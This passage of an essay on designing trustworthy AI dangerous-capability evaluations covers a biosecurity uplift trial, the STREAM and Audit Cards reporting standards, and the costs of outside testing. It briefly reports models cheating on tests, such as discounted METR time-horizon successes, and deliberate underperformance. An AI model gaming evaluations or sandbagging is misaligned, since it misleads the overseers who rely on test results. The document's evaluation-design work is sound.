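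| Supply the models | The developer, with the institute checking the versions | The versions, tools and safeguards | Access to any model without safeguards |
| Recruit and assign people | A university recruits them, and the statistician assigns them at random | Who may take part, how many, and how to treat people who drop out | Names, and who is in which group |
| Run the trial | The university | Training, hours, pay and permitted websites | The participants' conversations with the models |
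| Grade the work | Outside biologists, working separately | The scoring guide and how to settle disagreements | Group membership, which the graders don't know either |
| Analyse and publish | The statistician analyses the data, and the university publishes | The analysis code and a deadline for the report | Hazardous details, including the steps where AI helped most |

With 93 people in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 30% to 50%. The developer might commit in advance to claiming "no large uplift" only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the increase is below 20 percentage points. Any other result would trigger stricter safeguards. The 20-point limit is an example, and biosecurity experts should choose the real figure. If about 30% of the internet-only group succeeded, the developer could make its claim only if the new model's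 group had a success rate at most about six points higher.

This rule puts most of the risk of error on the developer. A model that gave no help would fail the test about one time in six, while a model that added 20 points would pass about one time in 40. A developer might reasonably object to those odds, but could improve them by paying for a larger trial.

The study is much weaker at comparing the two models. If the old model raised success to 40% and the new one to 50%, detecting the difference would take about 390 people in each group. Computer-based tasks are better for detecting small improvements, because the developer can repeat them thousands of times on both models.

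How a trial handles dropouts can decide its result. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, AI's apparent benefit in growing cells fell just short of statistical significance when they counted every participant. Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the internet group, a significant difference (p = 0.025). A team that chose between these analyses after seeing both could have reported whichever it preferred.

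The redesigned study can copy several other details from the same trial. An independent statistician assigned participants using public random numbers, so anyone could check the assignment for interference. Two couriers who took no part in the assessment collected the samples, and staff mixed samples from both groups before testing them. The organisers blocked AI tools for the internet group, although four of its 76 members admitted to occasional use. Organisers of the redesigned study would also have to monitor AI use, because participants can use it at home.

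A biosecurity advisory board would review the report for hazardous details, as one did for Hong and colleagues, but no one from the developer would serve on it. The report would state how many passages the board had removed and why. The study would still measure only what novices can do with harmless materials. Experts would have to test separately how much the model could help a skilled attacker.

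### How existing proposals compare

STREAM is a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. McCaslin and colleagues drew it up after consulting 23 experts, including some from AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover whether the developer set thresholds in advance, whether graders were blinded and how well they agreed, which model version the developer tested, and how uncertain the scores are. They also cover how long staff had to consider the results before release. Reporting these details would expose many of the faults in the DSM trials but wouldn't prevent them. A developer could choose its own tasks, grade them itself and still meet every criterion by disclosing this. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can follow the standard even if the underlying test is badly flawed.

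Reed and colleagues checked three reports against the STREAM standard, all published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind before the standard came out. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were partly met by at least one report, so each company could improve by copying the others. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, fully describing how testers drew out the model's abilities, and saying what evidence would have changed the conclusion. The last omission is the most serious, because a conclusion isn't based on the test if no result could have changed it.

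Staufer and colleagues propose Audit Cards, in which each report would state who the evaluators were, how the company selected and paid them, what access and time they had, and who reviewed their work. They scored existing reports from 0 to 2 on each feature. The average was 1.25 for describing what was tested, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for selection, pay and conflicts of interest. Audit Cards would help readers judge an evaluator's independence, but Staufer and colleagues refer evaluators to other work for details of method, such as how to sample tasks. They also accept that outsiders may struggle to verify what a card discloses.

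Both proposals could encourage developers to fill in forms instead of improving tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which describes a related system for collecting published results, calls this risk "safetywashing": a developer may present complete documentation as if it were evidence of a rigorous test.

OpenAI's playbook is more useful on how to run the test. It recommends that evaluators state whether they are measuring a model's best performance, comparing models or testing safeguards, because each purpose needs a different harness. It also recommends checking every test for cheating, refusals, broken tasks, leaked answers and deliberate underperformance. These checks can change a result greatly. METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about six once human reviewers had discounted successes that came from cheating.

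The playbook doesn't discuss who should pay evaluators or control what they publish, and it doesn't ask anyone to set thresholds in advance. OpenAI also asks evaluators to run its models at least once in Codex, its programming tool. That is sensible, since many customers and attackers will use Codex, but it gives the company some influence over how an independent test is set up.

A more radical proposal is for outside organisations to run every test in a system card by one published method. Methods now differ between developers and between models from the same developer. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported scores for 477 of the 500 problems, while Anthropic has used all 500 since Claude 4. Anthropic averaged 25 runs for Claude Opus 4.6 but five for Opus 4.7. A common method would make scores comparable, and outside testing would prevent developers from dropping unfavourable runs.

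But under the proposal, companies would still tell the outside organisation which tests to run, so they could leave out an awkward one. With a shared method, any faults in the tasks would also affect every company's results, and the method wouldn't show whether the scores predict anything in real use. None of the four proposals requires an outsider to draw the tasks at random, although the lack of such a draw was among the most damaging weaknesses of the 1979 trial.

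### Cost, speed, secrecy and weak set-ups

If the redesigned trial lasted as long as the one by Hong and colleagues, its 279 participants would spend about 41,000 hours in the laboratory. At an assumed $25 an hour, their pay alone would be about $1 million. A company worth more than $1 trillion can afford that, but few universities can. Developers could pay into a common fund, alongside governments and charities, so that no evaluator depended on one company. Public money already supports some of this work. The US Los Alamos National Laboratory funded *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), while OpenAI provided access to ChatGPT and technical advice.

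Most of the rules cost much less than a laboratory trial. Registering a threshold, logging every run and hiding model names from graders would add little to the cost of a test the developer already plans to run. The developer could reserve trials with people for models that come close to a danger threshold in cheaper tests.

Speed is a stronger objection, because an eight-week trial can't fit into the few weeks before a release. Under the proposal for standard outside testing, developers would hand over a nearly finished model at least one week before release, which is enough time for automatic tests but not for a study with people. A developer could begin the trial with an earlier version, then compare that version with the final one on computer-based tasks. If the final model did much better, the trial's reassuring result would no longer apply, and the developer would have to delay the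 release or add safeguards, which would sometimes be expensive. The delay wouldn't be worth it for low-risk models, but a company that says its model may be near a dangerous threshold has a weak case for refusing to wait.

Secrecy is easier to handle. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave hazardous details out of the public report and give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then states publicly what it has checked. A developer that can't publish its test plan can publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the plan. The code reveals nothing useful about the plan, but an inspector who later sees the plan can confirm that nobody has changed it. This protects against thresholds being changed later, but not against a plan that was poor from the start.

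The remaining objection is that a standard method may not reveal everything some models can do. OpenAI cites a test by the AI Security Institute in which a model performed up to 59% better when the limit on the text it could process was raised from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance was still rising at the higher limit.

Evaluators can avoid this by running each model twice, once with the standard harness and once with the best one available, and publishing both scores, as ARC Prize did for GPT-6 Astra. In a test for dangerous abilities, outsiders should be free to improve on the developer's harness, with a budget based on what a serious attacker could spend. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, evaluators should report it as a lower bound.
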